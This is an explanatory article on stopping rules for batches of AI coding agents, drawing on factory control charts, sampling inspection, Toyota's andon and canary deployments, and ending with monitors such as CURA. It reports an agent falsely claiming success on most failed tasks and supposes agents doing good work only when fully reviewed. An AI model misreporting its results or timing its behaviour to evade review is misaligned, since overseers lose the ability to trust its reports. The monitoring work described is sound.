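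With known failure rates, a team that needs only the early end can replace the 2 in the formula with 1. The margin falls to about 2.3, and the first suspect run in the example is about run 173. Roughly 40 of the 63 runs from there to the alarm passed, and rechecking those passes at ten minutes each takes just under seven hours. Runs in progress at the alarm add to this time. The failed runs need no review, because the team can retry those tasks after fixing the fault.

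Laboratories work backwards from the alarm, retesting patients' samples in groups of ten until a whole group needs no correction. They take that as roughly the point where the error began. This works well when an error distorts nearly every result, but drift may spoil only some of the agents' passes. If 30% of passes after the change are bad, a group of ten will contain no bad passes about 3% of the time, rising to about 35% if only 10% are bad. The review then stops too soon. It is safer to keep going back to the lower bound even after a clean group, starting with the results that later tasks have already used.

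Sentinels run at regular intervals provide another limit on how far back to check. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* tells laboratories to assess every result since the last control that passed. In this example, a batch whose sentinels last passed after run 150 would have 85 runs to assess. This is more than the chart suggests, but it doesn't depend on the chart's assumptions.

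### Finding the cause

The estimated range also narrows the search for a cause. In the example, a software update at run 190 is much more likely to be the cause than one at run 120. Checking logs of model names, software versions and changes to shared files may therefore reveal the cause before anyone runs a test.

If the cause of an alarm is unclear, the team can test one possible cause at a time and keep everything else fixed. It can start with the test environment, because checking that takes minutes and needs no agent, and leave the task mix until last, because testing that needs the most runs.

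| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Without an agent, rerun the tests on the original code and on patches that passed early in the batch | Tests that used to pass now fail |
| Shared state | Run the sentinels with the current shared files and with a copy saved at the start | They fail only with the current files |
| Agent software | With the saved files, run the sentinels on the current version and on the one used for the baseline | They fail only on the current version |
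| Model service | With the saved files and old software, compare the current service with another model whose normal sentinel results are known | Only the current service does worse than normal |
| Task mix | Run random samples of early and late tasks side by side | Early tasks fail at their usual rate, and late ones fail more often |

The last test needs about 80 runs of each kind to reliably distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 40% one. Recalculating the chart with risk-adjusted scores takes much less work, so it should come first.

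If every test finds no fault, the alarm may have been false or the fault may have cleared. Gruber and colleagues note that brief faults, such as a clot in a pipette, can disappear before the next control and so go undetected. In either case the team can resume the queue, but it should recheck the suspect runs.

### Restarting

After a repair, the controller should run the sentinels again before launching anything else. If they pass, it can reset the chart's sum to zero, since the old evidence concerned a fault that no longer exists. If nobody found or repaired anything, the sum should keep its value. If it were reset after each pause, a persistent fault could cause repeated pauses without the sum ever reaching the upper limit.

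A CUSUM that is reset to zero after an alarm is slow to signal again if the repair didn't work, because it has to climb all the way back up. Lucas and Crosier (1982) addressed this with a head start, which means starting the CUSUM at a value above zero (JMP, *Statistical Details for Average Run Length*, 2021). The head start makes the next alarm come sooner if the problem remains, and it has little effect on a healthy process because the sum soon falls to zero.

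In the standing example, starting at half the limit, 3.1, cuts the average delay in detecting an unsolved problem from 53 runs to about 32. With 115 tasks left, it also raises the chance of a false stop from about 1.5% to about 4.5%, which is still below 5%. Restarting with ten agents instead of 50 limits the damage if the alarm returns. A second alarm after a repair is a good reason to end the batch and wait for a person.

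The baseline should not include drifted runs. Suppose a team adds 100 runs with a 40% failure rate to its 500 healthy ones. The estimated normal rate rises from 20% to 23.3%, and a chart set for that rate takes about 76 runs to detect a rise to 40%, instead of 53. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) found that a CUSUM for pass/fail data gets drastically worse when its assumed rates are even slightly wrong.

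The runs just before an alarm are also a biased sample, because the chart stops on a bad streak. In the example, 18 of the 39 runs after the chart was last at zero failed, or 46%, even if the true rate was 40%. If the change was deliberate, such as a move to a new model, the team needs a new baseline, but it should come from fresh runs that someone has checked. Laboratories that switch to a new batch of reagent usually estimate the new mean from ten measurements taken on different days, and update it as more results come in. A controller running overnight can't get new runs checked, so it should keep the old baseline or leave the remaining tasks for the next day.

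## What manufacturing learned about stopping

Manufacturers have used stopping rules for a century, and much of what they learned is about the harm of reacting too often. Hospitals later applied the same rules to patients, who vary far more than machine parts do.

### Two kinds of variation

Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, proposed the control chart in an internal memo in May 1924. He distinguished two kinds of variation. Ordinary variation comes from many small causes that are always present, such as slight differences in raw material. Nobody can trace a faulty item to any one of these causes. Other variation has a cause that someone can find and remove, such as a worn tool. An alarm on the chart means such a cause is likely enough to be worth looking for.

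The distinction matters because correcting ordinary variation makes it worse. Bell's engineers had noticed this by 1920, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a lathe cuts rods whose lengths vary around the right value with standard deviation σ. After each rod, the operator moves the setting by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction. If a rod comes out 0.02 mm too long by chance, the operator sets a healthy machine 0.02 mm too short. Each new rod then has its own chance error minus the previous one:

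error with adjustment = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁

If the chance errors are independent, the variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the standard deviation is 41% larger than if the operator had left the machine alone.

Automatic controls can overreact too. *A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification* (Pestana and Brilhante, 2025) describes a potato-chip line whose heater control sometimes cools the frying oil too much after a temperature spike, or overheats it after a cool spell.

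Editing the agents' shared instructions after every failure in a batch is the same mistake. In the standing example, a healthy batch would lead to about 80 edits, each changing the process for every later run. The rulebook in Anthropic's migrations grew when the same error appeared in several files. Repetition is a much better trigger because it suggests a cause that can be found.

Stable variation can still be unacceptable. If a team can't tolerate a 20% failure rate, halting the batch won't help, since tasks in the next one will fail just as often. The team has to improve the agents, the instructions or the tasks between batches.

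### More rules, more false alarms

A Shewhart chart is slow to detect small changes, so Western Electric's 1956 handbook described extra rules that workers could apply by eye to spot suspicious patterns of points inside the usual limits. Engineers call them run rules, where "run" means a streak of points on the chart, not an agent's attempt at a task.

In *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, Champ and Woodall (1987) calculated how often each rule raises a false alarm, assuming the points are independent and normally distributed. Knoth reprints their figures in *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*.

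| Chart | Healthy ARL | Points to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Points to detect a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits at 3 standard deviations only | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Plus 2 of 3 points beyond 2 standard deviations | 225 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Plus 4 of 5 points beyond 1 standard deviation | 166 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Plus 8 points in a row on one side of the mean | 153 | 15 | 2.0 |

Each rule speeds up the detection of small shifts but barely helps with large ones. Klein's *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart* reports that adding all three rules lowers the healthy ARL to 92. For a batch charted as twenty blocks, that raises the chance of a false alarm from about 5% to about 17%, by a rough calculation that counts alarms in both directions. Adding rules to one chart makes false alarms more likely, just as adding charts does. Choosing the rules after seeing the data would make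 them more likely still, and Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules* advises users to choose beforehand.

A team that wants the extra sensitivity can widen the limits until the healthy ARL returns to its original value, and Knoth's software calculates how far. Klein instead replaced the standard rule with a single rule that gives an alarm when two successive points fall more than 1.78 standard deviations from the mean on the same side. This keeps the healthy ARL at 370 and detects a shift of one standard deviation in 26 points instead of 44. The original chart is faster only for shifts above 2.6 standard deviations, and by one point at most.

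Klein acknowledges that an EWMA with the same healthy ARL needs only 10 points to detect that shift. He said manufacturers still used run rules because the EWMA and CUSUM seemed to require too much calculation for the shop floor, and because organisations change slowly. A batch controller can do the arithmetic, so run rules have little to offer an agent batch.

However, a healthy ARL of 92 is sometimes long enough. Klein mentions an industrial user that replaced the three extra rules with a single rule giving about as many false alarms, and nobody reported the false alarms as a problem.

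The calculated rates also depend heavily on the measurements being independent. The potato-chip line takes eight temperature readings in each two-minute frying cycle, or 4,800 a day. A Shewhart chart of the cycle averages should give a false alarm about every 12 hours. But when Pestana and Brilhante charted the data from 2 January 2025, when the factory never halted production, the chart signalled. It still signalled when they required two successive averages outside the same limit, which by their calculation should happen by chance only once in 229 days. They blamed messy data and concluded that standard charts would stop the line unacceptably often.

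Correlation between successive readings, which was 0.634 that day, may explain much of the problem. If the correlation fades steadily as readings get further apart, the cycle averages vary about 1.8 times as much as the chart's formula assumes, and the chart would give a false alarm about every 20 minutes on a healthy line. Results from agents that share a service or a repository can also be correlated and cause false alarms in the same way.

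### Sampling inspection

Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's, addressed a different question in 1943, which was how much of a continuous flow of products to inspect. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out his plan:

1. Inspect every item until *i* in a row are good. This number is the clearing number.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items.
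3. On finding a defective item, return to inspecting everything.

The plan adapts easily to human review of agent results that have passed their tests. Suppose the clearing number is 20 and the fraction is one in five. A reviewer checks results 1 to 20, finds them all good, and starts checking every fifth one. The twelfth of these, result 80, is bad, so the reviewer checks everything from result 81. Result 93 is also bad, which restarts the count. Results 94 to 113 are all good, so sampling resumes at 114. The reviewer has read 65 of the first 113 results.

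If a share *p* of passing results is bad, the long-run share that the reviewer reads is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

and the share of results that are bad and go unnoticed is p(1 − F), provided that the reviewer recognises every bad result and someone fixes it.

| Bad results before review | Share reviewed | Bad results left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 41% | 2.9% |
| 8% | 57% | 3.4% |
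| 20% | 96% | 0.9% |

The last column never exceeds about 3.4%, however bad the work gets, because worse work triggers more review. Dodge proved that his plan guarantees such a ceiling, but he assumed a stable process. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that a ceiling exists without that assumption, although at a different level.

An extreme case shows how much stability matters. Suppose the agents do only good work during full review and only bad work during sampling. Each cycle then has 20 good results followed by an average of five bad ones, and the reviewer catches only the last. Four results in every 25, or 16%, are bad and unnoticed. Real agents are unlikely to follow this pattern, whether by chance or by design, but picking the sample at random at least prevents them from predicting which results a person will read. Derman, Johns and Lieberman,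 in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, calculated the maximum rate of missed defects for several variants that change what the inspector does after finding a defect.

The plan can require more review than a team can provide. A period of full review lasts 36 results on average when 5% of results are bad, but about 430 when 20% are, which is more than the whole batch. For a queue that runs over several days, a long period of full review can be used as a signal to stop. If the team halts the queue whenever 100 reviews pass without 20 good results in a row, a period of full review ends in a halt about 2% of the time when 5% of results are bad, and about 80% when 20% are.

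The plan works only if most results that pass the tests are good. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed their tests. At that rate, the chance that the next 20 results are all good is about one in a million, so the reviewer would almost never leave full review. The plan suits mechanical migrations with strong tests better than open-ended bug fixing.

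### Stopping the line at Toyota

Toyota UK Magazine describes every assembly-line worker as an expert who may stop the line on seeing a threat to a vehicle's quality, so stopping doesn't depend on a count of problems building up. Workers signal through a system called andon, using a cord above the line or, in some plants, a button.

Pulling the cord rarely stops the line at once. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's account of the procedure. When a worker pulls the cord, a lamp shows which station needs help, and a supervisor hurries there. The line keeps moving to the next fixed position, where each station has completed one whole job. It stops there only if the supervisor hasn't solved the problem, so nobody has to leave a job half done.

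The supervisor has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to a handbook by Liker and Meier cited in Lean Blog (2026). Even a full stop affects only one segment, because stocks of part-finished vehicles between segments keep the others supplied (Lean Blog, 2024).

Published frequencies count calls for help, not actual stops. Gemba Academy cites the virtual tour of Toyota's Kentucky plant for a figure of 5,000 pulls a day. The plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day, which works out to 2.5 pulls per vehicle. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report of 2,000 pulls a week at one Toyota plant. The two figures are too far apart to average, and they may reflect different plants or different ways of counting.

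The same BBC report put the figure at two pulls a week for Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. It attributed the low number to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Lean Blog (2007) also questions whether Ford simply had fewer problems.

An agent can make a similar call by marking a task as blocked instead of forcing a result. A team can chart the rate of these calls, but a rate near zero isn't necessarily good, especially if the instructions discourage agents from giving up. The pause described in the previous section resembles Toyota's fixed position, since the controller runs a quick check before deciding whether to halt the batch. But an unattended batch has no supervisor to repair a problem within 30 seconds, and sentinel tasks can only show that something is wrong.

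Toyota also expects its team leaders to use quiet periods to investigate earlier andon calls and prevent repeats, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026). A team that restarts its queue of agent tasks each morning without investigating why it halted benefits much less from its alarms.

### Duncan's economic design and its critics

Frequent alarms are affordable at Toyota because most of them cost a few seconds of a supervisor's time. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan showed how to include such costs in the design of a chart. In his model, a machine starts out healthy, and a fault of known size arrives at random, at a known average rate. Inspectors measure *n* items every *h* hours, and the chart gives an alarm at *k* standard errors. Duncan looked for the values of *n*, *h* and *k* that minimise

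loss per hour = sampling + searches that find nothing + searches that find the fault + income lost while the fault lasts

Tighter limits cause more fruitless searches but shorten the time a fault lasts. Larger or more frequent samples also shorten it but require more measurement. Duncan let the machine keep running during a search, whereas course notes from Auburn University require a stop after every point outside the limits, which makes each false alarm more expensive.

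The problem is simpler for a batch because automatic tests check every run anyway. The only choice left is the alarm limit, which can be set with the earlier formula for the best false-stop rate.

William Woodall criticised this approach in the 1980s. The cheapest design often gives many false alarms, which lead workers to make needless adjustments and to stop trusting the chart. Duncan's equation accounts for neither effect, and it requires costs and fault rates that few factories know.

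The batch formula has the same weakness. When a false stop is priced at $200, the formula gives a false-stop rate of about 5%. If the team counts only computing time and prices a false stop at $40, the rate rises to about a quarter of healthy batches. People would soon ignore such a rule, and the formula doesn't account for that.

Erwin Saniga's remedy, published in 1989, was to minimise cost subject to a ceiling on false alarms and a minimum power to detect faults. A team can do the same by first capping false stops at, say, 5%, then finding the cheapest limit that meets the cap. Zwetsloot and colleagues, including Woodall, still want costs to influence the limits, but they object to the habit of aiming for a healthy ARL of 200 or 370 whatever the application.

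### Hospitals and unequal cases

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's test to three sets of past records, using the same kind of risk-adjusted scores as Steiner and colleagues. The records covered heart operations on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the subject of a public inquiry; older patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 people; and adult heart surgery in London.

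With reasonable alarm limits, the test would have signalled at Bristol once the national surgical register for 1991 had appeared. For Shipman, it would have signalled in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison. The London surgeons did not differ significantly from what the researchers expected.

The Shipman result strongly supports putting effort into the baseline. Changing the data and the comparison moved the alarm by twelve years, far more time than a better chart is likely to save. Bristol also supports this, because no chart could compare the hospital with national results until somebody had published them.

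In both cases, however, the researchers chose records they already knew to be suspicious, whereas a health service would have to monitor every doctor. If 30,000 doctors each had a chart with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 30 innocent doctors would come under suspicion.

Monitoring one type of operation is easier than monitoring a mixture. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* cites an argument that charting would have revealed excess deaths sooner in a series of the same kind of operation on newborn babies. But it warns against using that method for live monitoring of a series that combines all types of patient and operation when there is no national standard for acceptable results.

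Hospitals can rarely respond to an alarm by stopping. St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants in September 2000 because of concern about deaths, but most patients can't wait for an investigation. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that many modern factories can't simply stop either, so an alarm may only lead people to watch the process more closely. They add that the ARL is most useful when an alarm does stop the process. An agent batch meets that condition unusually well because its remaining tasks can wait in the queue.

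### Factory conditions that agents don't meet

A factory can compare every rod with one target length, but two agent tasks may have almost nothing in common. Risk adjustment helps, as it did in surgery, if a team can predict which tasks are hard. A team running agents also has an advantage over factories and hospitals, because it can restore the original files and repeat exactly the same task.

A baseline has to come from a stable process. Machines tend to wear out gradually, but a vendor can replace an agent's software overnight. If updates arrive weekly, a team that runs 400 tasks a week will never collect 500 baseline runs from a single version. The team can finish the baseline only by staying on one version for a few weeks.

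**Ease of measurement.** The potato-chip factory gets an oil temperature reading every 15 seconds, and that temperature directly affects the quality of the chips. Agent tests take nearly as little effort, but they leave a lot unmeasured even when they pass, and it is more accurate to have a person read the change for ten minutes. Dodge's plan is therefore more relevant to agents than to a factory whose gauges can check every part automatically.

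The potato-chip line runs twenty hours a day, six days a week. If a halt leads someone to a faulty heater, the repair pays for itself over months of production. A batch of 400 agent runs is over in a night, and an alarm at run 350 can protect at most the remaining 50 tasks. Fixing the fault behind the alarm may benefit later batches, but only if they use the same model, software and files.

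## What canary deployments learned about rollback

A factory chart compares today's parts with a baseline from the past. Companies that run websites and apps can instead compare the old and new versions of their software while both are running. They send a small share of traffic to the new version before releasing it to everyone. Engineers call the version on trial a *canary*, after the birds that miners once used to detect dangerous gases.

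### Two versions at the same time

Kaul and Phillips's *Introducing Kayenta* describes the canary software that Google and Netflix developed together. A small random share of traffic, for example 1%, goes to the new version. Another share goes to a control, a freshly started copy of the old version, and the rest stays on the existing deployment. The control has to be fresh because software that has run for weeks behaves differently from software that has just started. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends giving both groups the same start time, size and traffic, so that only the version differs.

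Kayenta compares measurements such as error rates and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. A high score lets the release continue, a middle one can send the decision to a person, and a low one triggers a rollback, which returns traffic to the old version. Google's internal system is stricter because a single failed check fails the whole evaluation (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*).

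The control matters because it runs under the same conditions as the canary. Suppose an overloaded service raises the failure rate of a batch of agent tasks from 20% to 30%. Compared with a historical baseline, the agents seem to have got worse. If a control group uses the same service, its failure rate also rises to 30%, and the difference between the groups stays at zero. Unlike risk adjustment, a concurrent control also cancels influences that nobody has measured or thought of.

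Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against before-and-after comparisons, which may, for example, compare a working day with a weekend if the release is on a Monday. It also recommends setting absolute limits in addition to comparing the canary with the control, because both can get worse together. The two often share databases and networks, and a bad canary can damage the control.

### What a small first release prevents

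If a new version fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail because of it. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2024 update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software as an example of the damage that changes can do when checks during deployment are inadequate. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, which grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals. If it had gone first to a random 1% of those machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

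The other example is Meta's own outage of October 2021, when a routine change to its backbone network made all its services unreachable for six hours. Trying the new configuration on 1% of users first would probably not have contained the fault, because everyone depended on the same network. A staged release limits damage only if engineers can separate the first stage from the rest.

The harm that canaries prevent is hard to measure. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation company Waze's estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovič and Beyer believe that Google's system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they note that teams without it have more such outages. However, the teams that adopted it may also have been more careful in other ways. Google's developers considered ignoring some failed checks at random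 to measure the effect, but expected the result to be too noisy.

### Netflix's sequential tests

Kayenta compares canary and control with the Mann–Whitney test by default, according to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*. That test is meant to be used only once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers ran such tests several times during a canary to catch problems early.

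To see how often this causes false alarms, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. At the 5% level, the standard Mann–Whitney and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests gave 57 and 64 false alarms, respectively. The sequential test they developed for Netflix gave none.

Their test compares whole distributions, because an average can hide a serious problem. Netflix tracks play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. If most waits get slightly shorter and a few get much longer, the average may not change, but some viewers will have a terrible experience. For each version, the test estimates the share of waits below every possible length and puts a margin of error around it. With n observations the margin is

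0.85 × √((ln(1 + ln n) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

where α is that version's half of the allowance for false alarms. The margins narrow as data arrive, but they are wide enough to remain valid at every check. If the two ranges stop overlapping at any length of wait, the versions differ and the test raises an alarm. It can also end in the new version's favour, once any remaining difference is confidently smaller than a tolerance that the developer has set.

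In one canary, the test detected longer play delays after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from starting on several devices. The test detected the drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds by comparing the times between successive starts. Lindon and colleagues say the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both canaries were selected because they were successes, so typical detection times may be longer.

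Comparing gaps this way assumes that events arrive at a steady rate during the test. That is reasonable for a few seconds of heavy traffic, but not for a rarely used device that needs hours of data. Lindon and Malek avoid this assumption in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* by looking only at which version each event comes from. They borrow Abraham Wald's example of two guns firing simultaneously at a target in gusty wind. The wind changes how often they hit, but if the guns are equally accurate, the next hit is equally likely to come from either.

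The same reasoning applies to failures. If the canary receives a share ρ of the traffic and fails r times as often as the control, the chance that the next failure comes from the canary is

ρr / (ρr + 1 − ρ)

If traffic is split evenly between the canary and the old version, the probability that a given failure came from the canary is 1/2 when the versions are equally good and 2/3 when the canary fails twice as often. A shared fault that doubles both failure rates doesn't change this probability.

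The test bets on which version will produce the next failure, and it learns from the counts so far. After *a* failures from the canary and *b* from the control, with an even split, the gambler's wealth is

2ᵃ⁺ᵇ × a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

and the test raises an alarm at 20 for a 5% chance of a false one. Seven failures that all come from the canary bring the wealth to 16, and an eighth brings it to 28. In one Netflix canary, a version of this test that counted successful starts took less than a second to detect a bug that would have affected about 60% of devices.

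Lindon and Malek also applied their method to a sign-up experiment in which the rates kept changing. Separate estimates that assumed a constant rate for each version eventually became inconsistent. The comparison between versions showed a winner in about one week instead of the planned nine.

### Noise and delay in later work

In later work at Meta, KL and colleagues found that false alarms were the main drawback of automatic checks, because engineers soon ignored or weakened any check that often failed for no reason. Netflix's two fast detections hadn't raised this problem. The false alarms came from limits that were too tight, groups too small to give a stable measurement, and faults in other teams' services. Meta lets a check skip the smallest canary stages, where there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

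Meta also built a tool that replays a proposed check on 30 days of past data, so that its owner can see which real faults it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. Over a year, the tool and related improvements reduced the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found nearly the same rate. Most owners never changed the default check, so improving the defaults helped more than improving the tools for writing custom ones. This is probably also true of agent tools, whose default breakers don't account for how often tasks normally fail.

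Results can also take a long time to arrive. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, consider memory leaks, which may crash a device minutes or hours after it starts. Their method compares the total number of crashes that each version would have caused by a given time if every device had run it. It calculates a separate margin of error for each version because, as they prove, the error in the difference generally lacks the fair-game property that the method's guarantees require. In data from a real canary, the method detected an increase in crashes almost immediately.

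Agent runs also finish at different times, but this method doesn't fully replace charting them in the order they started. A new version that fails sooner, but no more often, will look worse for a while. In Lindon and Kallus's simulation, the new version led at first because its results came sooner, but the old version later overtook it.

Little research covers canary deployments of machine-learning models whose data are changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a model retrained in response to drift may have learned from corrupted data. The canary deployment then compares a new model that may be faulty with an old version that was already failing.

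### Failure limits in batch systems

General-purpose batch systems mostly use fixed failure limits and have no control group. AWS's *Using Map state in Distributed mode for large-scale parallel workloads* describes one such system in Amazon's Step Functions service. The user sets the number or percentage of failures to tolerate, and the whole batch fails once failures exceed either limit. The default is zero, which would stop a healthy batch in the standing example after five runs on average.

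The percentage is a share of all tasks in the batch, including those that haven't started. A 25% limit on 400 tasks therefore allows 100 failures, whenever they occur in the night, so it detects drift as slowly as the limit on total failures discussed earlier.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a similar setting. A user can cap the number of failed tasks in a job, and the system terminates the entire job if more tasks than that fail (Kubernetes, 2025). *KEP-3850*, the design proposal, gives the example of a team that wants to stop running software tests when more than half have failed, because a compilation error would make them all fail and running the rest would waste money.

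A 50% limit works well for that kind of total failure, but it doesn't catch drift. In the standing example, even if drift starts with the first run, only about 160 of the 400 tasks fail, so the job never reaches the limit. Like the threshold in Inspect, these limits miss an agent that finishes with broken code, unless its program reports failed tests as an error.

Running tasks in parallel weakens the limits further. By default, Step Functions runs up to 10,000 tasks at once, so all 400 would start immediately, leaving no queue to halt. The service may also keep running tasks for a time after the batch exceeds its limit. If the user has added a retry rule, it reruns every task, including the ones that succeeded, which could be very expensive with agents. A team using such a system for agents should limit the number of parallel runs and save finished work separately.

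### A control arm for agent tasks

A team can build a canary-style comparison into an agent batch. Before each task starts, the controller randomly assigns it to either the current setup or an older one, the control arm. The control arm uses a pinned model version, agent software and instructions, so none of them update automatically. If the current setup starts to fail more often than the control arm, the cause is probably a difference between the two, such as an overnight software update.

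A task should stay in its canary or control group for all its steps and retries. Google gives similar advice for processing pipelines, where moving a piece of work between canary and control workers makes the two groups harder to compare. The older setup may normally fail a little more often, so the chart should track changes in the usual gap between the groups.

Control runs aren't wasted, because they complete real tasks. If the older setup fails 25% of the time and the current one 20%, an even split adds about 10 failures to a batch of 400, and a 10% control arm adds about two. The larger cost is in evidence. If a share *c* of N runs goes to the control arm, the comparison is about as informative as

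N × c × (1 − c)

runs judged against a perfectly known baseline. The table applies this to a batch of 400 in which both groups normally fail 20% of tasks.

| Share in the control arm | Control runs | Equivalent runs against a known baseline | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 4 points |
| 25% | 100 | 75 | 5 points |
| 10% | 40 | 36 | 7 points |
| 1% | 4 | 4 | 20 points |

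A 1% control arm is enough for a large website but useless here, because its standard error is as large as the drift in the standing example. Even the best split between the two arms loses three quarters of the evidence.

Using control runs greatly lengthens the detection delay. Suppose the controller pairs each current run with a control run and scores the pair on a CUSUM. The sum rises by 0.37 if only the current run fails, falls by 0.61 if only the control run fails, and otherwise stays the same. By a rough calculation, this chart needs about 160 runs to detect a rise from 20% to 40% with a 5% chance of a false stop, compared with 53 runs for a CUSUM with a known baseline. Only 80 of the 160 runs use the drifted setup, which limits the damage, but drift that starts in the second half of the night will often go undetected.

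Netflix's tests would take longer still, because they make fewer assumptions. Even if drift were present from the start, Lindon and Malek's test would need about 300 runs with an even split and 1,200 with a 10% control arm. It ignores successes, which is convenient when a website can't observe them all but discards useful data when every agent run reports a result. The test that compares whole distributions would need about 560 diffs per group to detect a doubling in diff size. With a 5% limit on false alarms, it needs at least 30 observations per group even if the two groups don't overlap.

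Netflix can use these tests because its data arrive quickly. In the 65 seconds the play-delay test took, an overnight batch of 400 agent runs finishes about one. Spinnaker's guide recommends at least 50 data points for each measurement, and each point may summarise many requests. By contrast, a 10% control arm of the overnight batch produces only 40 results, each from a single run. Each observation also costs more in an agent batch. *AgentAssay* adapts Wald's sequential test to comparisons between agent versions because each trial may cost between $0.01 and $1.00. Long coding tasks can cost more.

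A small control arm is therefore more useful over many nights than within one. Ten batches with a 10% control arm provide 400 control runs and 3,600 runs of the current setup, which lowers the standard error of the difference in failure rates to about 2 percentage points. That is enough to show whether a gradual rise in failures comes from the current setup or from harder tasks, which a saved baseline can't show by itself. Sentinel tasks need fewer runs to give a quick answer after an alarm.

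### When both groups drift together

A comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't reveal changes that affect both groups equally, including some that should stop the batch. For example, a broken main branch makes correct work fail in both groups. Two model versions from the same vendor may run on the same overloaded machines, and a vendor can change how it serves a model without changing the version's name. A shared fault that makes nearly every task fail also hides any difference between the setups.

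The groups can also affect each other. If an agent in the current group breaks a shared function, later tasks in the control group will fail too, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Lindon and Kallus's method, like most analyses of randomised experiments, assumes that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's result. Giving each group its own copy of the repository and the shared instructions would meet this condition, but someone would have to merge the two sets of changes in the morning.

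When a website team is deciding whether to withdraw a new version, it makes sense to cancel out faults that the old and new versions share. A batch controller has to decide whether any more tasks should run, and a broken test environment is a good reason to stop even if it affects both arms. A team with a control arm should therefore keep the CUSUM against the saved baseline and read it alongside the comparison between arms.

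| Current runs against the saved baseline | Current runs against the control arm | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Fault in the current model, software or instructions | Move the remaining tasks to the older setup |
| Worse | No clear difference | Shared fault, harder tasks, or too few control runs | Pause and test the environment |
| Normal | Worse | Easier tasks are hiding a decline, or the baseline is out of date | Move the remaining tasks and check the baseline |

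Moving tasks to the older setup is the batch equivalent of a rollback. It lets the work continue without waiting for a person, and the control runs have already shown that the older setup can handle the night's tasks. It helps only if the controller still has tasks to move, so a deliberate model or software change should begin with a small group of tasks. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. With hour-long agent tasks, the controller could start 20 on the new version and wait for them all to finish before giving the new version the rest of the queue.

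## Tests of change detection on AI agents

Manufacturers and website operators have used stopping rules long enough to learn where they fail. The evidence on AI agents is newer, and most of it concerns monitors that follow a single run step by step and try to detect whether it is going wrong, as E-valuator does. Far fewer studies cover drift across runs, which a batch controller has to detect.

### An alarm for a single run

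Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, monitored an agent that works a desktop computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. It attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, and failed 71. The agent never declared that it had failed. It ended 64 of the failed tasks by claiming success, ran out of steps in six, and was stopped by a content filter in one.

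The agent's final reports were useless for detecting failures. It claimed success in 90% of failed runs and 92% of successful ones, so a chart of those claims would hardly change if the failure rate doubled. Its reasoning during the runs was more informative. Phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" appeared in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones.

CURA combines six signals at every step. They are the rate of such phrases over the last ten steps, the amount of text the agent produces, how unusual the step is for that type of action, how far the next screenshot differs from a prediction, and two measures of whether the agent keeps returning to the same screens. CURA expresses each signal in standard deviations from normal, with the sign chosen so that higher means riskier, and adds them up to get S. A CUSUM then accumulates the result:

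Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

Kumar and colleagues set the alarm limit without needing examples of failure, using successful runs that they had kept apart from the ones used to define normal. They tried limits from the highest down and kept the last one that passed a statistical test, which gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the chosen allowance.

| Allowed false-alarm rate | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
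|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the middle setting, the alarm caught 30 failures and flagged 19 successes, so about four alarms in ten were false.

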